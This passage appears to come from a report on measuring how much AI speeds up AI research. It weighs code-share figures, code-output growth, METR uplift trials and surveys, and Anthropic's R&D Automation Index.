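Newman suggested tracking the share of research tasks that AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times. A modest speedup across a growing range of tasks would count against his objections, while a large speedup confined to a few would support them. Tracking this share requires a full list of the tasks in building a model, and in 2025 he knew of no serious attempt to make one. Anthropic has since sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it. But according to Tadepalli, it has published only the aggregate shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks lag behind.

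## The share of code written by AI

Coding is the part of AI research that companies can most easily measure, because their software records every line added to the codebase and, with some gaps, whether a model wrote it. They therefore often describe AI's role in their work by the share of code that AI writes, or by how much more code each person now produces.

### What the companies count

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first put AI's share of the company's code at around 25% and later at more than 30%, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. AI's share of new code reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, though engineers still had to approve what AI wrote, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both figures cover the whole company, including products such as search and email,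 so they are weak evidence about AI research. In a survey by the software firm Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a higher figure from Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, who put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

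The choice of which code to count can nearly double the estimated share. Before Anthropic published its measurement, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. Neither count is clearly right for research, where a throwaway script may produce the result that settles a question.

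Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article it compared the figure with 2021 to 2025, which makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until 2025. The word "typical" is more misleading. Kwa pointed out that the figure is a mean, so a few very prolific people could account for much of the rise. Anthropic itself thought that 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* added that the figures were unaudited and came out days after the company had filed to sell shares to the public.

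The 80% share and the factor of 8 are not quite consistent. If each engineer merges 8 units of code for every unit in 2024, and Claude writes exactly 80%, the remaining 1.6 units exceed an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers who have mostly stopped typing are unlikely to be writing more by hand than before. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to lines by Claude that its method misses and to code that other software generates automatically. If people write no more by hand than they did in 2024, and Claude writes everything else, its share is at least 7 units out of 8, or 87.5%.

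### Why a share is not a speedup

Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing 1,000 lines of code. AI now writes 900 of those lines, and she writes the other 100 in 2 hours. Her gain depends on how long she spends instructing the AI and then checking and correcting its work.

| Hours spent directing and checking AI | Total hours on code | Coding uplift | Hours for the old week's work | Researcher uplift |
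|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 0.91 | 42 | 0.95 |
| 17 | 19 | 1.05 | 39 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 1.67 |

AI writes 90% of the code in every row. If checking takes 2 hours, she finishes a week's work in three days. If it takes 17, she gains almost nothing, and if it takes 20, she loses time. The last column follows Amdahl's law, so its values would be higher if the extra code could replace some of her other work.

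A share puts a ceiling on the coding uplift. Even if checking took no time, she would still need 2 hours to write her own 100 lines, so her coding could be at most 10 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a share of 25% allows a coding uplift of at most 1.33, and 75% at most 4. These ceilings assume that all lines take equally long to write and that AI doesn't help with the lines she types herself. A share sets no minimum uplift. The ceiling also becomes less useful as the share approaches 100%, since it rises from 10 at a share of 90% to 100 at 99%.

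By October 2026, Pichai had called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He instead cited changes in output and quality. In the four weeks after Google launched its model Gemini 4 Argon, engineers submitted 30% more code changes, while rollbacks (reversals of earlier changes) fell by a third. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third, the fraction of changes reversed roughly halved. This is some evidence that engineers did not get the extra output by checking less carefully. But four weeks is a short period, and Mint noted that the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI. They also compare Argon with Google's earlier AI tools, so they do not measure the gain over having no AI.

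Anthropic described human code review as a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude read proposed changes before they merge. It estimated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a company study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to a report on the same study in Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

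### Kwa's inference from code output

In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code. Output is more informative than a share because it reflects both how much faster coding has become and how much time people choose to spend on it. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a new line is worth as much as an old one. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, the uplift is then

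*U* = *M*^*b* = 8^0.5 = 2.83,

where *M* is the growth in code output and *b* is the share of time that coding used to take.

Estimates based on the coding uplift depend heavily on the elasticity, σ, which is unknown. Kwa found that estimates based on code output hardly depend on it, provided that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
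|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so producing 8 times as much code requires an enormous coding uplift, which frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, they spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller coding uplift explains the same output. Researcher uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

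Kwa showed algebraically why this happens. For σ near 1,

ln *U* ≈ *b* ln *M* + *b*(1 − *b*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The bracket contains two opposing effects of a higher σ. The term (ln *M*)²/2 is there because a given coding uplift is worth more when code can replace other work, and the term −ln *M* is there because the observed output implies a smaller coding uplift when σ is higher. They cancel when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.4. At *M* = 8 the bracket is 2.16 − 2.08 = 0.08. Multiplying by *b*(1 − *b*) = 0.25 gives 0.02, so raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%.

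The result is much more sensitive to *b*, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admitted substantial uncertainty. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift reaches 2 only if the share was at least a third.

Kwa then dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. He divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. He also assumed that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

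If low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines requires a speedup of 9.4 on low-stakes code and 2.1 on the rest, and researcher uplift is 2.33. If it took 30%, the speedups are 44.9 and 3.6, and the uplift is 2.66. Both uplifts are below 2.83 because most of the extra lines are low-stakes, so the value of the code rises only about 5 to 7 times. This version is also less robust, because changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code moves the uplift by up to 17% in either direction.

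### Are the new lines worth as much as the old ones?

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa took 1.83 as a central estimate, though he called it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

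Kwa doubted that wordiness inflates the figure by more than a factor of about 2. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and later models did not seem much wordier. This argument covers only the rise from 2.5 to 8. If the initial 2.5-fold rise were all padding, real output would have grown 3.2-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8. Kwa also conceded that code could become more bloated as researchers stop having time to read it.

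Lines of code are a noisy measure of work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared the lines that one member of METR's technical staff committed each day with an estimate of the minutes of work in that day's tasks. Lines explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates. Averaging over a large company removes much of this noise, but it can't correct for a general decline in the value of a line.

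People may also write code that they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He argued that if people choose to write such code, and can produce it at most 25 times as fast as ordinary code, each line should be worth at least 4% as much as an ordinary line.

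That minimum is too low to support the estimate. Suppose researchers still write 1 unit of ordinary code, and the other 7 units are marginal code. If each marginal unit is worth 4% of an ordinary one, the code is worth 1.28 units and researcher uplift is only 1.13. At 20%, uplift is 1.55. To reach an uplift of 2 when marginal code is worth 10% as much as ordinary code, about 3.6 of the 8 units have to be ordinary. Kwa's model already allows for some decline in the value of extra code, so subtracting the full reduction would count part of it twice.

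### Time and headcount

Kwa also assumed that researchers divide their time rationally. They might code too much because it has become fun, is convenient or is company policy. Suppose σ is 1, coding is 5 times as fast, and a researcher increases her coding from half of her week to 80% of it. Her code output rises eightfold (5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5), so Kwa's method gives an uplift of 2.83. But she now does only 40% as much other work, so her true uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.8. Keeping her old schedule would have given her an uplift of about 2.2. Anthropic stated that it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason for writing too many but not the others.

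A change in who writes code could also distort the average. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months, and its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Kwa thought this unlikely to matter much, since salespeople who take up coding would usually lower the average. Later evidence partly supports him. According to Business Today, managers now make twice as many commits (saved sets of changes), and non-engineers write and deploy code too. If these people write less than full-time engineers, the average understates the engineers' gain. However, Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and more experienced people might produce more even without AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, so a change in staff cannot fully explain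 the increase.

The purpose of the code matters more. If most of the growth went into commercial products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company-wide figure would overstate the gain to research. Kwa acknowledged that the research gain would then be smaller, but he had no breakdown of the code to check whether this was the case.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his estimate too much because of one metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has grown only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6 under the simple formula. He was also less sure than Kwa which population the average describes.

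Kwa concluded that the uplift was probably more than 2, with a central estimate of 2.5. He noted that this estimate leaves out AI's help with other tasks. A speedup of 1.3 on those would raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa and Rush differ mainly about the value of the new code. Public data on line counts cannot settle that disagreement, but Anthropic could investigate it by having people or models grade a sample of the code.

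### From 8 times to 45 times

Anthropic published much higher numbers in October 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, and average daily code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Taken at face value, these figures imply that output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, after growing about 1.4-fold in the quarter before.

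Some of this growth could be real, since the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. But the two figures may measure different things. The June figure counted merged lines, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". It also noted Anthropic's warning that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Until Anthropic explains how it counts contributions, the factor of 45 is a poor guide to how quickly output has grown since June.

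People cannot be checking most of this code line by line. If the engineer in the earlier example produced 45,000 lines a week instead of 1,000, checking them would take her 100 hours even at the fastest rate in the table. She would have to rely on AI reviewers and tests, or accept code that nobody has read.

Kwa's method also stops being robust at this level, because 45 is far from e². If half of time is spent coding, a 45-fold rise gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1 and 12.2 if σ is 2. An uplift of 3.7 would require coding to have become about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The two higher uplifts would require the new lines to be about as valuable as those of 2024, which is no easier to believe because most of the new lines may have no human reader.

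### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Studies of other developers find smaller increases. He et al. reported in July 2026 that the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase) from 802 developers had reached 2.09 times its baseline. Counting pull requests doesn't reward wordy code, although developers can inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. If these developers also spent half of their time coding, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.4.

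Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, to 2.8 times its former level, but raised software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Kwa's formula would have predicted a gain of about 1.7 times rather than 1.3, so either the extra code was worth less than the old code or other work, such as testing and deciding what to build, limited releases. If the same relation between activity and releases held at Anthropic, 8 times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work.

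This comparison is rough, because the 180% is the largest effect in the study and one release may contain more improvements than another. A laboratory's researchers can also use a program without releasing or marketing it. They can run an analysis script the same afternoon and use the result to choose the next experiment. A larger share of the added code might therefore lead to useful output in research than in commercial software, but neither study measured this in research.

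## Uplift experiments and productivity surveys

Line counts show how much more code people produce with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken them without it. Researchers can measure this by having people do some of their work without AI and timing them. Surveying people about how much AI helps costs less, but their estimates have usually been higher than the measured gains.

### Timing developers with and without AI

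Developers normally decide when to use AI, and they probably use it most on tasks that suit it. If those tasks go quickly, it is hard to tell whether the AI helped or the tasks were easy. In a randomised trial, a developer lists the tasks she plans to do, and the researchers randomly choose which of them she may do with AI. Over enough tasks, the two groups are about equally difficult on average, so a difference in completion times should be due to the AI.

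METR ran a trial of this kind with the AI tools of February to June 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took.

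The estimates recorded how much the developers expected AI to help and let METR correct for differences in task length. METR compared how far the actual times departed from the estimates in each group. The developers made their estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, so these could not favour either group. METR could not hide the assignment from the developers once work began, because there is no placebo for a coding assistant.

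The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%, according to the trial's abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A 20% saving would be a coding uplift of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). The measured uplift was 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), so the developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

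The setting was hard for AI. The developers had worked on their mature projects for five years on average and knew them well, but had only moderate experience with AI tools. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR also ran an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks and found that its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The time needed to bring such code up to a project's standards may partly explain the slowdown. METR examined 20 possible explanations and could not rule out an effect of the experimental design, but thought it unlikely to be the main cause.

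METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it provides little evidence about the tools that laboratories used in 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because most later estimates for AI laboratories rely on people's reports of their own productivity.

### Developers who will not work without AI

METR started a second trial, with newer tools, in August 2025. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 more were recruited from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in total. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data had become an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. The table gives METR's (2026) published estimates for both trials and the coding uplift each one implies.

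| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

On these figures, AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up within a year. However, both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. The interval for the returning developers runs from a coding uplift of 1.6 to a slight slowdown. Only ten of the original sixteen developers came back, so the change between the trials may partly reflect who returned.

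METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Many developers came to rely on coding agents during 2025, and a growing number did not want to do half of their work without them, even when METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. Those who did take part became more selective about tasks, and 30 to 50% of developers in METR's surveys said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would have been too painful.

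Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9.6 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each. With AI, all ten take 73 hours instead of 100, a coding uplift of about 1.37. But if she leaves those three out of the trial because she is unwilling to do them by hand, the trial covers only the other seven, and its estimate is a saving of 4%, or an uplift of 1.04. The estimate is also too low if the developers who gain most from AI are missing from the trial.

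METR therefore thought its estimates were probably lower bounds, and it is probably right about the direction of the bias. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The first trial had shown that such expectations can be very unreliable, but METR's argument only requires developers to be roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most, even if they exaggerate how much it helps with all of them. That is much easier to judge. The size of the bias is harder to assess. METR noted that the missing developers and tasks seemed to be a minority, which limits the bias, but also that they include the heaviest users of AI, who may matter most for forecasting.

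A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. METR also found other faults that it judged less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on tasks that are slow by hand, the recorded times without AI will be too short. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran and had trouble saying how long the task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the finished work was not the same in both groups.

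No simple change to the design fixes all of this. METR could run shorter, better-paid trials, hoping that more people would follow the rules. It could set everyone the same tasks, but then developers would no longer be doing the work they would have chosen. Or it could ban AI altogether for some developers, which would stop them from holding back individual tasks but would probably drive more people away. As AI improves, working without it also becomes relatively more laborious, so METR expected trials to become more expensive as the effect they measure grows.

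### Asking what AI is worth

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR mainly asked about value, meaning how much more useful work people produced because they had AI. It also asked about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

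Gains in speed and gains in value can differ widely, as an example adapted from METR's report shows. A researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, without AI. She spends the other 4 building a website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so her speed gain is 3.9. But she would never have spent three weeks building a website by hand. If the website is worth as much to her research as 6 hours of her usual work, she has produced 42 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a value gain of 1.05.

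The speed question is also ambiguous. It can refer to the tasks she would have done anyway, which go no faster, or to the tasks she actually did, for which the answer is 3.9. METR suspected that people answering Anthropic's surveys had the tasks they actually did in mind, and so overstated their gains. The trials fall somewhere in between, because developers choose their tasks knowing they may have to do them by hand, and so leave out many tasks worth doing only with AI.

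METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, which is close to researcher uplift; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them; and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for the speed question.

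Some of the answers did not fit together as METR had expected. Copies have to divide up the work and coordinate, so people should need more copies than months, but their answers for copies were not clearly higher. The fraction and the number of months should have expressed roughly the same answer, but they differed noticeably. METR still considered the responses broadly consistent and removed only 10 of the original 359. The discrepancies suggest that many people had only a rough sense of their gain, and that a slightly different question could change their estimates.

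METR also asked people the same question about three dates. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Respondents therefore expected growth in the gain to slow, from about half in the first year to a quarter in the second.

### Why METR doubted the answers

The figure for 2025 matches what the developers in METR's first trial believed, although they were actually slower with AI. Most survey respondents were not in that trial, and they estimated gains in value rather than time. But METR thought the two gains were close in the trial, because AI had not yet changed which tasks people chose. If people in 2026 overstated their gains as much as the developers had in 2025, a reported multiplier of 2 would mean a true multiplier of about 1.3. People had much more experience with better tools by 2026, so there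 is no strong reason to expect the same error, but a true multiplier well below 2 is plausible.

METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have put too much weight on it. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leaned slightly towards thinking its staff were more realistic, but could not show it.

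METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts did not match what it believed agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It knew too little about the remaining two to judge. Seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the median, but none of them was clear evidence of a tenfold gain in value.

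The sample may be biased too. METR found its participants through GitHub, academic directories, its own professional networks and the social network X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong or unusual views about AI may have been more willing to answer.

As a rough check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month, which is consistent with people finding the tools very valuable. METR considered this weak evidence. A worker who produces twice as much does not usually earn twice as much, so she may be willing to pay far less for the tools than they are worth to her employer. METR also used an AI model to guess people's salaries. A better version would take AI away from some participants for a month, so that their answers had consequences.

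### From 2 to 12 at Anthropic

The productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff have grown much faster. The company's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 gave a median of about 2 times, but METR noted that fewer than 20 people took part. A Slack poll of 130 people gave a figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, implying about 6 times for that model.

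These figures are hard to compare because the samples changed and the questions were unclear. METR described Anthropic's earlier surveys as focused on speed. When Anthropic published the fourfold gain, it did not explain exactly what it asked or how long people spent answering. Accounts of the October polls also differ. The Indian Express described an average productivity gain of around 12-fold, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) described staff working up to 12 times faster. The website example shows that this difference in wording could matter a great deal.

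METR made the October figure public in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also covers the company's overall progress. METR rated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. But it also concluded that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although they were "challenging to interpret", as the newsletter writer thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The same answers might also be consistent with a much smaller gain, so they are weak evidence of a doubling.

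### Redwood Research's case against 4

When Anthropic published the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company's researcher uplift was 4. His best guess was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he had low confidence in both.

Greenblatt disbelieved the figure partly because Anthropic had not said which kind of productivity it meant. Staff who compared their current tasks with and without AI could honestly answer 4 even if their research had gained much less. It was also unclear how far Anthropic endorsed the figure. The company wrote that it took the result seriously and that it matched its own experience of the model. But Greenblatt thought that well-informed employees who had considered the question in some detail believed the uplift was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

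A true uplift of 4 would also have been far above what he expected. He tentatively estimated that believing it would move his median forecast for an automated coder from about four years away to about 1.3 years. This explains why he wanted much better support for the figure than a poll, though it isn't evidence against the figure. Outsiders could not test the model themselves because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

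Greenblatt suggested surveying employees who clearly understood the different meanings of uplift and were interested in forecasting AI, even if the sample was not representative. METR instead emphasised getting enough respondents. A large poll averages out individual errors but not shared misunderstandings. But a small group of people who follow AI forecasting closely may share the same assumptions about how fast AI is advancing.

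His guess of 1.55 was only an informed judgement about Mythos Preview. By his formula, that uplift would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Unless METR was badly wrong, the uplift in October was probably well above 1.55.

The same formula gives an overall speedup of about 3 for an uplift of 12, which is more than METR measured. But if labour matters less than Greenblatt assumed, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.55, the speedup is only about 1.7. The measured pace of progress therefore does not rule out an uplift of 12. The quality of the polls is a better reason to doubt it.

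### Tasks, jobs and organisations

Converting even a perfectly measured coding uplift into a progress multiplier takes several steps. Suppose a laboratory's researchers gained as much as METR's returning developers, whose coding uplift was 1.22. If coding takes half their time and AI helps with nothing else, their researcher uplift is about 1.10 by Amdahl's law. Software progress is then only about 1.05 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, because the researchers have no more chips than before.

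The calculation shows why saving 18% of the time on coding tasks is very different from doubling research speed, but it is not an estimate for any real laboratory. The developers in METR's trial maintained open-source projects, where other people would rely on the code for years. A researcher's script may have to work only once, and nobody else may ever read it, so AI could save her much more time. She may also use AI to plan experiments and interpret results, which a trial of coding tasks leaves out.

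A survey about people's whole jobs avoids some of these steps, because respondents can take account of meetings, thinking and failed experiments when they judge how valuable a month of their work was. But they still have to imagine a month without AI. By 2026, the average respondent to METR's survey had been using AI for programming for 19 months, and many respondents may no longer remember clearly how long things used to take.

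Gains to individuals may also fail to add up across an organisation. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR's trials timed single open-source contributors, not teams working on shared products with the complications of a company. Suppose four engineers pass their code to a fifth, who reviews all of it and has no time to spare. If AI lets the four write code twice as fast but does not help with reviewing, the team finishes no more than before, even though all four could truthfully report that they work twice as fast.

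Self-reports can also understate the gain from AI. A team may reorganise around AI and gain more than its members notice in their own work, and agents may complete research that no employee would count as their own output. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If they do, asking researchers about their own productivity will miss a growing part of AI's contribution.

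METR recommended asking managers and people who study productivity inside a company, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost. Managers can see when one team's extra code adds to another team's backlog, and they may count the work of agents that don't belong to any one person. They would still have to guess what their teams would have achieved without AI.

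## Measuring how much research work is automated

Employees find it hard to say what they would have achieved in a month without AI. A company can instead list the tasks that make up AI research and grade how much of each one AI now does. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such figures in autumn 2026. These figures cover far more of a researcher's job than a count of lines of code does, but they do not convert directly into a progress multiplier.

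### Levels of automation

Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad to show which parts of AI research people still do, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier laboratory. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI tried to split any task with two parts that AI might take over at very different times.

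It then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. The last column below applies the scale to a hypothetical engineer watching a large training run.

| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | She reads the graphs and logs herself |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | She sometimes asks a chatbot what an error message means |
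| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs and she works out what to do |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together | AI diagnoses a fault and writes the fix she asks for |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to keep the run healthy and approves its repairs |
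| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI looks after the run and she reads about it later, if at all |

Automating two tasks to the same level can save very different amounts of time. At level 4, for example, the engineer might approve a repair in a minute or spend an hour correcting it. Moving from level 2 to 3 may also save more or less time than moving from 3 to 4. Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective and warned that the list could go out of date, since AI systems that share information directly may not need the memos that people write for one another.

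### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned each an automation level. Anthropic weighted the categories by how much staff time they take.

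On this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person. The 90% includes the 26% (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3.

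The share above a threshold can jump even if AI improves steadily. Suppose automation levels across tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. Raising every task by about 0.84 of a level would lift the share above the threshold from 1% to 26%, and another rise of the same size would lift it to 85%. The index could therefore climb much faster in the next six months than in the last six without any acceleration in AI, and then flatten as it approached 100%.

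If the judge rated every task half a level too high, the same arithmetic would put the true share in August at about 5%, not 26%. An error that large would presumably have inflated February's figure too, so the evidence for a rise is stronger than the evidence for the 26% figure. The records may also overstate AI's share, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher may think for an hour without recording it.

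Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. A simple check would be for people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the AI judge's ratings. Outside evaluators could do this, since Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

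### What a share of 26% implies

If the 26% were a share of the work that people used to do, AI would do 10.4 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week. If this took none of her time, she would have 29.6 hours of work left and be 40 ÷ 29.6 = 1.35 times as fast. If she spent a tenth of the 10.4 hours supervising the AI, she would be 1.31 times as fast.

However, Anthropic sampled its tasks from July 2026, when AI had already changed what people did. If the weights are the hours that staff spent that month, she spends 26% of her current week, or 10.4 hours, supervising AI-led work and the other 29.6 hours on everything else. AI-led work must then take some of her time, because work that took none would have a weight of zero.

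Suppose the AI-led tasks are ones she always had to do, and they now take a tenth of the time. She does in 10.4 hours what used to take 104. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 104 + 29.6 = 133.6 hours, so she is 3.3 times as fast. AI leads 78% of the work measured by how long it used to take (104 ÷ 133.6), but that work now takes up only 26% of her week.

Or suppose all the AI-led tasks are new. She spends 10.4 hours directing agents that build tools and run checks she would not have bothered with before. If an hour of this is worth as much to her research as an hour of her old work, she has gained nothing, even though AI leads a quarter of the work on her timesheet. She presumably chose the new work because it is worth somewhat more, so her uplift is probably a little above 1.

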